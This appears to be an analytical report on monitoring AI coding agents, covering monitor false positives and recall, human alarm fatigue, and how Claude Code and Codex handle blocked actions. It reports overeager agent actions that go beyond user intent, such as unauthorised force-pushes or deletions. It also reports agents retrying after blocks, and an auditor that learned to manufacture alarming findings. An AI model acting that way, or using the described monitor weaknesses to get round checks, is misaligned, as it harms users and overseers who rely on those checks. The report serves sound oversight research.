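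The tuned gate halved the false positive rate but hardly changed the separation. If the developer had instead checked every action, with a threshold strict enough to lower the false positive rate to 5.9%, the normal model predicts a recall of about 70%, close to the gate's 72.8%. The gate's clear gain was that it used 69% fewer tokens for roughly the same tradeoff between false positives and recall. By the same calculation, Claude Code's second stage, which uses extra computing on flagged actions, raises the separation from about 2.9 to 3.6.

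The tuning also rewrote the instructions for the model that did the checking, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the gate itself. Without the rule about three suspicious actions, checking every action gave 61.7% recall and a 7.4% false positive rate, while the tuned gate gave 63.0% recall and a 4.4% false positive rate. With the rule, checking everything therefore caught more harm mainly because it gave suspicious verdicts more chances to add up.

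The false positive rates are uncertain because the test had only 68 harmless runs. The tuned gate flagged 4 of them, and checking every action flagged 8. On a separate set of 33 harmless runs, tuning raised the false positive rate from 12.1% to 24.2%. The recall figures also depend on refusals. Claude sometimes declined to examine a transcript with harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues counted that as a flag. Of the tuned gate's 59 detections, 14 came only from a refusal, and recall could be as low as 55.6% without those 14.

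The gate also misses harm that its rules do not describe. In five harmful runs that only the full check caught, the gate had skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were clicks in a web browser. The log recorded them by element number, which was not enough for the gate to identify what the agent had clicked.

### Exact checks and better evidence

Some failures can be detected without a language model's judgement. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, compared a monitor trained on healthy runs with a program that recalculates the total an agent reports from the data the agent received. The trained monitor caught 54% of failures with a false positive rate of 17%. The program caught 60% and raised no false alarms in 63 runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. Because the program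 both missed fewer failures and raised fewer false alarms than the trained monitor, it improved the tradeoff rather than just applying a stricter threshold.

Exact checks work only for mistakes that somebody has anticipated. In Kezendirane's test, two fixed rules caught all 14 cheating runs and flagged one of 35 honest failures, which was better than any of the models did. But the rules caught none of the runs where the agent added extra orders. A developer can use exact checks for known problems and a language model for the rest, provided the developer also tests the model on unfamiliar problems.

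Simple statistical detectors can also beat a language model at a narrow job. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that reported success when they had failed. Classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these false reports as the best language model for the same number of human reviews. Advani tested the classifiers on tasks that were not in the training data, but this does not show that they would work in a different environment. The word-frequency detector tested by Abbasi and colleagues dropped to chance when the environment changed.

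Better evidence can also help a monitor catch more failures at the same false alarm target. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) monitored a simulated household robot that carries out a series of planned movements without replanning partway through. Their monitor predicts what the robot's cameras should record if the movements are working, then compares that with the actual footage. With a target of false alarms in at most 5% of successful episodes, it caught 77.9% of failures in time, compared with 48.6% for a version that was not given the planned movements.

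More evidence did not help Kezendirane's small monitor, Llama, in the same way. With a computed list of what each action had changed, it caught 13 cheating runs instead of 10, but it also flagged 20 honest failures instead of 10. The list nearly gave away the answer, so the limit was probably the model's ability to use it.

### Ranking alarms after the monitor has raised them

A company that cannot replace its monitor can still choose the order in which people read the alarms. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and test set. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms in each combination were false. The monitors' own scores were little help in finding the false ones. Among the 5% of alarms with the lowest suspicion scores, 12 of 27 were false, about as many as in a random selection.

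The researchers used positive-unlabeled learning. A classifier normally learns from labelled examples of two classes, such as harmful and harmless. Positive-unlabeled learning uses labelled examples of only one class, plus an unlabelled collection that contains both. The classifier learns what the labelled examples have in common and looks for similar ones in the collection. Here, the labelled examples were 40 transcripts per combination that the monitor had passed and that were known to be harmless. The alarms were the unlabelled collection, so nobody had to label them for training.

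The harmless transcripts that a monitor passes tend to differ from the harmless ones it flags, so a classifier trained on the passed ones may learn to repeat the monitor's mistakes. To counter this, the method shifts the known harmless examples towards the boundary between passed and flagged transcripts and reduces the penalty for treating a plausible false alarm as harmless. It trains three classifiers this way, trains a final one to match their median ranking, and then refines the order by comparing related alarms.

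With a review budget of 5%, or 27 alarms, the method found 22.7 false alarms on average, compared with 17 for the best competing method. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, 638 of them false, it found 94 false alarms in its top 5%, or roughly 200 alarms. The same competitor found 66, and ranking by the monitors' own scores found 34. More than half of the alarms in the method's top 5% were genuine, so a company could not safely dismiss them unread.

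This ranking puts the alarms most likely to be false first, whereas the company with 200 reviews a day read the most suspicious outputs first to find harm. Starting with likely false alarms makes sense when the aim is to release blocked work or restore suspended accounts quickly. It is a poor way to find harm, since only 4 or 5 of the first 27 alarms in the smaller test were genuine. The ranking also matters less when harm is rare, because if 99% of alarms are false, reviewers will find plenty of false ones in any order.

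The ranking improves on the monitors' scores, but not by enough to replace review. In the smaller test, the top fifth of the list held 27% of the false alarms and 14% of the genuine ones, so dismissing that fifth would remove false alarms at about twice the rate of genuine ones. Yan and colleagues do not suggest doing this, and their method keeps every alarm. Once the monitors had processed the transcripts, fitting the classifiers took less than three minutes on one graphics processor.

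### Training with harmless cases

A monitor trained mostly on harmful examples may learn to report harm where there is none. Rosu and Wang (2026) showed this with auditors, which are models that question another model to discover whether it has a hidden tendency. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, they describe training Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models that had secret instructions to behave in a particular way. Some early attempts rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were. Others rewarded correct results but used only models with something to hide, so the auditor lost nothing by assuming that every model did. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions it had not established.

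The researchers then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and added models with no secret instructions to the training. They found these harmless cases necessary to keep the false positive rate low. In the best version, half of each training batch was harmless. The auditor's score for avoiding false positives stayed at 99.6%, and its score for the quality of its investigations reached 72.7, above the 68.0 of the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The quality score doesn't measure recall, so it doesn't show whether training on harmless cases made the auditor miss more hidden behaviour.

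Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, measured both kinds of error. They trained a small model to check an agent's actions before they run. After initial training, it flagged 30.7% of safe actions, and the researchers tried several ways to correct this:

| Training | Recall | False positive rate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 91.1% | 30.7% | 1.85 |
| Larger share of safe examples | 76.2% | 15.5% | 1.73 |
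| Standard reinforcement learning | 88.3% | 24.7% | 1.87 |
| Extra weight on whichever class has more errors | 86.4% | 21.6% | 1.88 |

Increasing the share of safe training examples halved the false positive rate, but it also lowered recall by 15 points and did not improve the separation between safe and harmful cases. In these results, adding harmless cases had much the same effect as raising the threshold. The choice of cases can matter more than their number. Zheng and colleagues kept the total number of training examples fixed but included harmless tasks that used the same tools as the harmful ones, so that the monitor could not treat the tool itself as a warning sign. This raised F1 from 69.2 to 75.2 on one test.

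The monitors in the last two rows of the table have almost the same separation, but their different thresholds noticeably affected useful work. On AgentDojo, the guarded agent completed 85.3% of harmless tasks with the monitor trained by standard reinforcement learning and 90.7% with the one trained with extra weighting. On AgentDyn, a similar benchmark, it completed 60.0% and 66.7%. Attacks succeeded 0.3 percentage points more often with the weighting on both benchmarks. The tradeoff was worthwhile here, because the stricter monitor prevented a lot of useful work while stopping very few additional attacks.

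## How people perform when most alarms are false

The company's 200 daily reviews find 3 or 4 of the day's 10 harmful outputs only if reviewers recognise every harmful output the monitor shows them. Without that assumption,

harm found = harm the monitor flags × share of it that reviewers recognise

If reviewers recognised half of it, the company would find fewer than 2 of the 10. In the normal model, perfect reviewers could find the same number in just over 30 reviews. The reviewers also work in poor conditions for spotting harmful outputs, because more than 98% of the outputs they read are harmless.

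### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic measured how well people catch dangerous commands when using the permission prompts that auto mode replaced. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed.

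The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate did not change.

The testers would have added little as a second check. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

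Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless.

The experiment also did not measure how often the testers or the monitor blocked harmless commands, so it is unclear whether the testers couldn't recognise danger or were just very reluctant to refuse. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, roughly the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts, their separation in the normal model would be about 0.8. If they refused 0.1%, it would be about 2.0, not far below the company's monitor. They missed most of the danger either way, but in the second case they might do much better if they had a reason to refuse more often.

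Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

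### When threats are common

People do better when they expect threats and see many of them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions in a browser game where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, such as reading a file of stored credentials.

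The average player caught two thirds of the threats, and 35.2% of players caught them all. A typical play had about ten commands, only three or four of them threats, which makes catching them all less impressive. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The rest of those who caught every threat, about two in five, did so partly by blocking more than one in five safe commands. At the other extreme, 7% of players approved everything.

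Players blocked a command that deletes old build files 45% of the time, and one that selects a company's internal package server 59% of the time. Wauters picked these examples because players often blocked them, so these percentages don't represent the average false positive rate.

The threat players missed most often was the command "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has named "analyze". A log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server, but 64.7% of players approved the command. Players missed three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run untrusted code. They seem to have judged the familiar command without reading the log.

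The players' higher recall does not show how much the frequency of threats matters, because the players, unlike Anthropic's testers, knew what to look for and had no other task.

People may not refuse prompts even when most of them deserve a refusal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

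One group decided whether to approve or block each of the 18 actions. They blocked 59.6% of the 7 excessive actions and about 6% of the 11 that the user's requests required. A second group decided only on 10 actions that a model had selected, including all 7 excessive ones. So 70% of their prompts were justified, a far higher share than in any realistic search for rare harm, yet they still approved 46.1% of the excessive actions.

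A third group set rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts on average, fewer than the first group, but approved two thirds of the excessive actions that reached them.

People may have approved some of the extra actions partly because they liked them. In the second group, 84% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 30% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. The prompts described each action neutrally and gave no reason to refuse it. The study therefore shows that precise alarms do not guarantee refusals, but it is weaker evidence of how people would treat an obviously destructive command.

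### How users avoid the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this doesn't prove they are careless. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would also approve almost everything. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything they see, although they may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

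Users' efforts to stop the prompts are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every Python or Node program, which in practice lets the agent run anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

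Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habits at OpenAI. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions by its internal coding agents, manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. Some users avoid these interruptions by switching to a mode without restrictions. Others write broad exceptions. For example, a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its approvals and sandbox turned off.

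Developers who carefully review an agent's code still seem to approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance.

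Knowing about the risks did not help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more freely. The survey relies on self-reported habits, but it suggests that warning users about the dangers is unlikely to be enough.

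These habits appear in records of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the command's effect clear. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, does not show what the script contains. The reports cannot show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm.

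People can approve fewer actions without supervising less. Wu and colleagues cite usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some users may be watching the work as a whole instead of judging each command.

### How a stricter check can let more harm through

When a monitor asks people to decide, the share of harm that it stops is the product of three things:

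harm stopped = share of work checked × share of harm flagged × share of flagged harm that people refuse

A stricter threshold catches more harmful actions, but the extra false alarms can lead users to bypass the monitor and reviewers to dismiss real alarms. Suppose a monitor blocks actions automatically, without a reviewer. It catches 80% of harmful actions when in use, and users bypass it in 5% of sessions, so it stops 95% × 80% = 76% of the harm. A stricter threshold raises the catch rate to 90%, but the interruptions lead users to bypass the monitor in 25% of sessions, so it stops only 75% × 90% = 67.5%. The stricter threshold is safer only if users bypass the monitor in fewer than about 16% of sessions.

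This assumes that harm is equally common in all sessions. The loss is larger if people bypass the monitor mainly for long, unattended tasks, where an agent can do more damage.

Fatigue can have the same effect on the company's review queue. Suppose one person reviews all the flags and recognises 17% of the harmful outputs in the first 50 and 5% after that, as in Anthropic's experiment. The monitor's top 50 flags contain 2.1 harmful outputs on average, and the reviewer finds 0.36 of them. The top 200 contain 3.5, but if the flags arrive in random order, most of the harmful outputs come after the reviewer's attention has dropped. The reviewer then finds only 0.28, fewer than in the top 50, despite reviewing four times as many outputs.

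The company can avoid this by putting the most suspicious flags first. The reviewer would then find the same 0.36 in the first 50 and another 0.07 in the rest. Splitting the flags among several reviewers would also help, if fatigue depends on how many flags each person has read.

The figures in both examples are illustrative. The studies above measured bypassing and fatigue separately, and none made a check stricter and then counted the harm that got through. Still, if a stricter check did let more harm through, a developer who measured only the monitor's recall could mistake the change for an improvement.

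### Alarm fatigue in other work

Other professions have dealt with frequent false alarms for much longer. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied security operations centres, where analysts investigate alarms about possible attacks on an organisation's network. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and 2 disagreed.

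The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, not a measurement. Most of those alarms were what another interviewee called "benign triggers", in which the tool detects what it was built to detect, but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name contained "drop table", which is also a command for deleting a database table. Every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database.

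Many false positives from AI monitors occur because the monitor lacks context. For example, a monitor might block a branch deletion that the user wanted, because the command is destructive and the monitor lacks information about the user's intent. An analyst who knows the organisation can often supply this context, as can the user of a coding agent, but an outside reviewer reading a transcript may not be able to.

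Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected the attackers' malware, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to one in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that feature off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools. If so, false alarms weaken both automatic and human responses to real attacks.

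Analysts can still be good at judging alarms. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees' verdicts were correct 83% of the time, although they could rarely give a correct justification. This accuracy figure does not show what share of genuine threats they caught, and people in a study may take more care than they would late in a shift.

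Laboratory studies distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means not taking precautions when it is silent. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017), 88 people carried out a simulated flight task while a second system gave warnings. The warning system was right either 90% or 60% of the time, and its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others.

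False alarms affected only compliance, and misses affected only reliance. Trust partly accounted for the effect of false alarms on compliance, but only in the high-risk group. An earlier study, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), found that false alarms affected both compliance and reliance. People who see many false flags may therefore start to ignore flags, and may also change how closely they check work the monitor passes. The size of the effect may not carry over to a monitor whose flags are correct 2% of the time, because even the less reliable system in the flight experiment was right far more often.

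Hospitals provide the largest body of evidence from daily work. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs, and they can override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

Expert reviewers judged many of the overrides appropriate, from 29.4% to 100% depending on the study. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for alerts about drug combinations. On its own, a high override rate could mean that doctors are tired or that the alerts are bad, and a 97% approval rate for an agent's commands is ambiguous in the same way.

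*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines alerts about drug combinations at hospitals that had already removed many unimportant alerts. Prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate. If they were typical, prescribers wrongly dismissed about 19% of all alerts. Some of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to a risk of heart damage or dangerously low blood pressure.

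People tend to respond less to alerts as they are repeated, which researchers call alert fatigue. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, fatigue from one type of alert may spread to others. If the same happens with AI monitors, frequent false alarms about overeager actions could make people less attentive to alarms about hijacked agents, even if the hijacking alarms are usually right.

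### The low-prevalence effect

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even without a machine that raises false alarms. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a simulated baggage search in which lowering the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested the effect on experts doing their normal jobs. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening work. Cancers made up about 1% of the scans in that period. The hospital's 14 radiologists did not recognise the added scans as tests, and they missed 30% of the cancers.

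Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. The researchers could not have run both halves of the study in the clinic, because the radiologists would have noticed a sudden rise to 50%.

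*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 laboratory comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. Small studies tended to find larger shifts in how much evidence people needed, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

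A higher threshold makes sense for someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, but reviewers who treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad will approve too much.

Inattention may also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Asking reviewers for stricter judgements would not help with these lapses, because a reviewer whose mind has wandered will miss harm whatever threshold they apply.

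About 1.7% of the outputs in the company's 200 reviews are harmful, which is close to the clinical case. If its reviewers missed 30% of the harmful outputs they read, they would find about 2.5 a day instead of 3.5. With the Anthropic testers' recall of 13.6%, they would find about one every two days. People whose job is to review flags are probably more like radiologists than like testers who wanted to get on with their coding. But reading an agent's transcript is a different skill from searching an image, so the 30% is only a rough guide.

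### Testing reviewers with planted cases

Many remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and using an eye tracker to show them which areas they haven't looked at. In another experiment, the effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that looked most like a target. It returned in a later version where they also had to say whether the item they chose really was a target. Ranking outputs by how suspicious they look may therefore be easier than deciding what to do about them, but reviewers have to do both.

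Adding known targets works better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T present in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. In one condition, about half of the students did 50 extra trials that always contained a T, and were shown afterwards where it was. The others did a separate block of 50 extra trials, half of which contained a T. Both methods helped students find more of the targets in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

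The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When people searched for two letters, they improved mainly on the one that appeared more often in the extra trials. Airports use a similar system that projects images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags, mainly to train staff and measure their performance.

Feedback on ordinary cases can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. People who use an agent may get similar feedback, since almost everything they approve turns out to be harmless.

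The company could add 10 known harmful outputs to its daily queue of 200. This would take about 5% more of the reviewers' time and raise the share of harmful outputs in the queue from 1.7% to about 6%. After 20 working days, the company could also use the reviewers' answers to the 200 planted cases to estimate their recall to within about 7 percentage points. The planted cases have to look like real harm. The company can imitate a deleted database or a known kind of hijacking, but reviewers who catch those cases might still miss a new kind of sabotage.

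## Coding agents that are blocked and try again

When Claude Code's auto mode or Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex blocks an action, the agent is notified and looks for another way to do the job. In the earlier calculation, trying again was the least wasteful response to a false flag if second attempts usually passed, and the most wasteful if the task kept setting off the monitor. The two products give some evidence of which happens in practice.

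### Which actions auto mode checks

Anthropic originally sorted the agent's actions into three tiers. The first tier covered reading and searching files, which cannot change anything, and any commands the user had already allowed. The second covered edits to files inside the project. Actions in these two tiers ran without a check. Everything else was in the third tier and went to the monitor, including other shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

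These exemptions prevent false positives as well as delays, because the monitor cannot block an action it never checks. They are safe only if the exempt actions are harmless, so when a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, stay in force. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive option through unchecked. It offers a setting that sends shell commands to the monitor even when a rule allows them, but each command then has to wait for the monitor's decision.

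Later versions changed which actions the monitor checks. According to Anthropic, it now checks edits to some files inside the project, including the version-control records and Claude Code's own settings. If a command would delete the user's home folder or a whole disk, Claude Code asks the user instead of the monitor, and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

The monitor applies written rules to the actions it checks. At launch it had more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security and skipping review on shared systems. The monitor has to judge an action by its effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's contents count. Users can override most of the rules, but only with a specific request. For example, asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites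 the branch's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not authorise one.

### What the second stage costs and saves

The monitor's quick first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, without reasoning. If it flags the action, the second stage receives the same input, except that the final instruction is now to reason carefully. This overlap lets the system reuse most of the first stage's processing, so the second stage takes less computation than a fresh check.

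Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If one in 1,000 checked actions is overeager, the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks per 10,000 checked actions and lets through about one more overeager action. The second stage is then worth having if missing an overeager action is less than about 800 times as bad as a false block.

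Anthropic says a false block results in a single retry, which might cost ten cents in computing. At that price, 800 retries would cost $80, far less than an overeager action that deletes a production database. If a false block really led to only one retry, that would be a reason to use the first stage alone.

The argument fails because each false block does more harm as blocks become more frequent. A task with 200 checked actions would average 17 false blocks with the first stage alone, compared with 0.8 with both stages. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after twenty blocks, or after three in a row. An average of 17 is close to twenty, and the chance of three in a row would be about one in ten even if the false blocks were independent. Many users would then be back to approving prompts, or would switch the checks off.

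### Fifty-two overeager actions

The 17% miss rate corresponds to nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of actions, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The increase from 6.6% to 17% is a difference of five or six actions. The second stage can only withdraw flags, so it cannot lower the miss rate, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

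The test set is small because each case required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and label it. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. If those are also harder for a monitor to recognise, the real miss rate is higher than 17%.

Anthropic also used the same 52 cases to tune the first stage and to compare versions of the monitor's input. A monitor usually does better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones, so the 6.6% in particular is probably too low. The synthetic set is large enough to give a narrow range, roughly 4% to 7% for both stages together, but it covers a different kind of harm, such as sending a password file to an unknown server. That is wrong under almost any instructions, whereas an overeager deletion may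 be wrong only because it goes beyond what the user meant.

The misses fit this explanation. In most of those Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase), the monitor took this as permission for a force-push that the user never mentioned. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It tells users that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

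The false positive rate has much less sampling error. Forty blocks in 10,000 calls give a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%. A bigger uncertainty is that Anthropic defines the rate as the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks, but does not describe how it established that the employees' calls were harmless. If it counted all ordinary traffic as harmless, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct. The calls also came from employees of one company, and another company's agents may use different tools and servers.

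### After auto mode blocks an action

When Claude Code gives an agent the reason for a block, it also tells the agent not to work around it. According to Anthropic, the reason in most sessions is now just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", rather than a written explanation. If the name doesn't show which part of a long command caused the block, the agent has to guess what to change.

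When a session reaches three blocks in a row or twenty in total, auto mode pauses until the user approves the action. In an unattended run, nobody is there to approve it. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run at either limit, but the current version refuses the action and lets Claude continue. A cluster of false blocks therefore no longer ends an overnight run, although the run may finish without a step it needed. An agent with a harmful aim also gets more attempts, where the old version would have stopped it.

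Random false positives would hardly ever reach these limits. At a rate of 0.4%, twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 checked actions, and the chance that any given three actions in a row would all be falsely blocked is about one in 16 million. When three blocks occur in a row, either the blocks are correct or something about the task triggers the monitor on every attempt. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks context about their infrastructure.

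Claude Code sometimes blocks an action without a verdict from the monitor. Many sessions now send actions to Anthropic's servers for review, and Claude Code denies an action if the server times out or returns an unreadable answer. These blocks are as much of a nuisance to the user as false positives, but a false positive rate measured on the monitor's verdicts doesn't count them.

### Denials in Auto-review

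OpenAI's monitor reviews only the actions that would reach outside Codex's sandbox, but it has more information than auto mode's monitor. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the monitor reads the agent's visible messages and the output of its commands as well as the user's messages, and it can look things up itself without changing anything. It can therefore often tell where the agent found a job's name, which auto mode's monitor cannot. The drawback is that it also reads text that the agent or an attacker may have written.

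When Codex's monitor denies an action, the agent receives the monitor's reasons and instructions not to pursue the same result through a workaround, to continue only by a substantially safer route, and otherwise to stop and ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

The second of Codex's limits counts only denials in recent reviews, whereas auto mode's limit of twenty counts denials over the whole session. A long enough session will therefore reach auto mode's limit through false positives alone. With a denial rate of 0.9%, Codex's window of 50 reviews would contain about half a denial on average, however long the agent had been working.

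Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped for the user | 3 |

In one illustrative snapshot, auto-review interrupted a person three times, compared with 720 times under manual approval. OpenAI notes that the proportions depend on the type of work and how the sandbox is set up. Across OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

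If denials were independent and occurred about 1% of the time, around 99% of second attempts would pass, well above the reported "more than half". The difference suggests that the task itself often causes the denial, leaving the agent no acceptable alternative. The comparison is imperfect because Codex tells a denied agent to stop and ask if it sees no safer route, so some of the agents that stopped may never have made a second attempt. Anthropic reports only that Claude "usually" finds another path.

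The three stops may also lose more time than the four detours and the 713 reviews combined. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who started a Claude Code agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the engineer. If it had stopped at 11 p.m. to ask a question, it would have lost six hours. The same stop at 11 a.m. might have lost a minute, but a count of interruptions would treat the two as equal.

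### Whether the denials were right

OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate comes from requests that users had themselves approved in March 2026. The monitor would have denied the other 0.9%, which is its false positive rate only if every request the users approved was harmless.

Suppose the sample contained 10,000 requests and the monitor caught 90% of the harmful ones. The same 90 denials could then mean very different things:

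| Harmful requests that users had approved | Correct denials | False denials | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 0.90% |
| 20 | 18 | 72 | 0.72% |
| 50 | 45 | 45 | 0.45% |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 0% |

So the false positive rate in that sample could have been at most 0.9%. Someone would have to examine each denied request to find the actual rate. The measurement leaves out requests that users refused, but including them would not reveal the actual rate either, because a user who changes plans may refuse a harmless action.

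A figure from Gusto, which makes payroll and other software for small businesses, is similarly ambiguous. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of the company's Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful. But false positives alone could produce the same figure. At a rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. One Gusto engineer recalled that the blocks he encountered made sense. His account is more informative than the 10% figure, but it is one person's experience, published in a customer story on Anthropic's own website.

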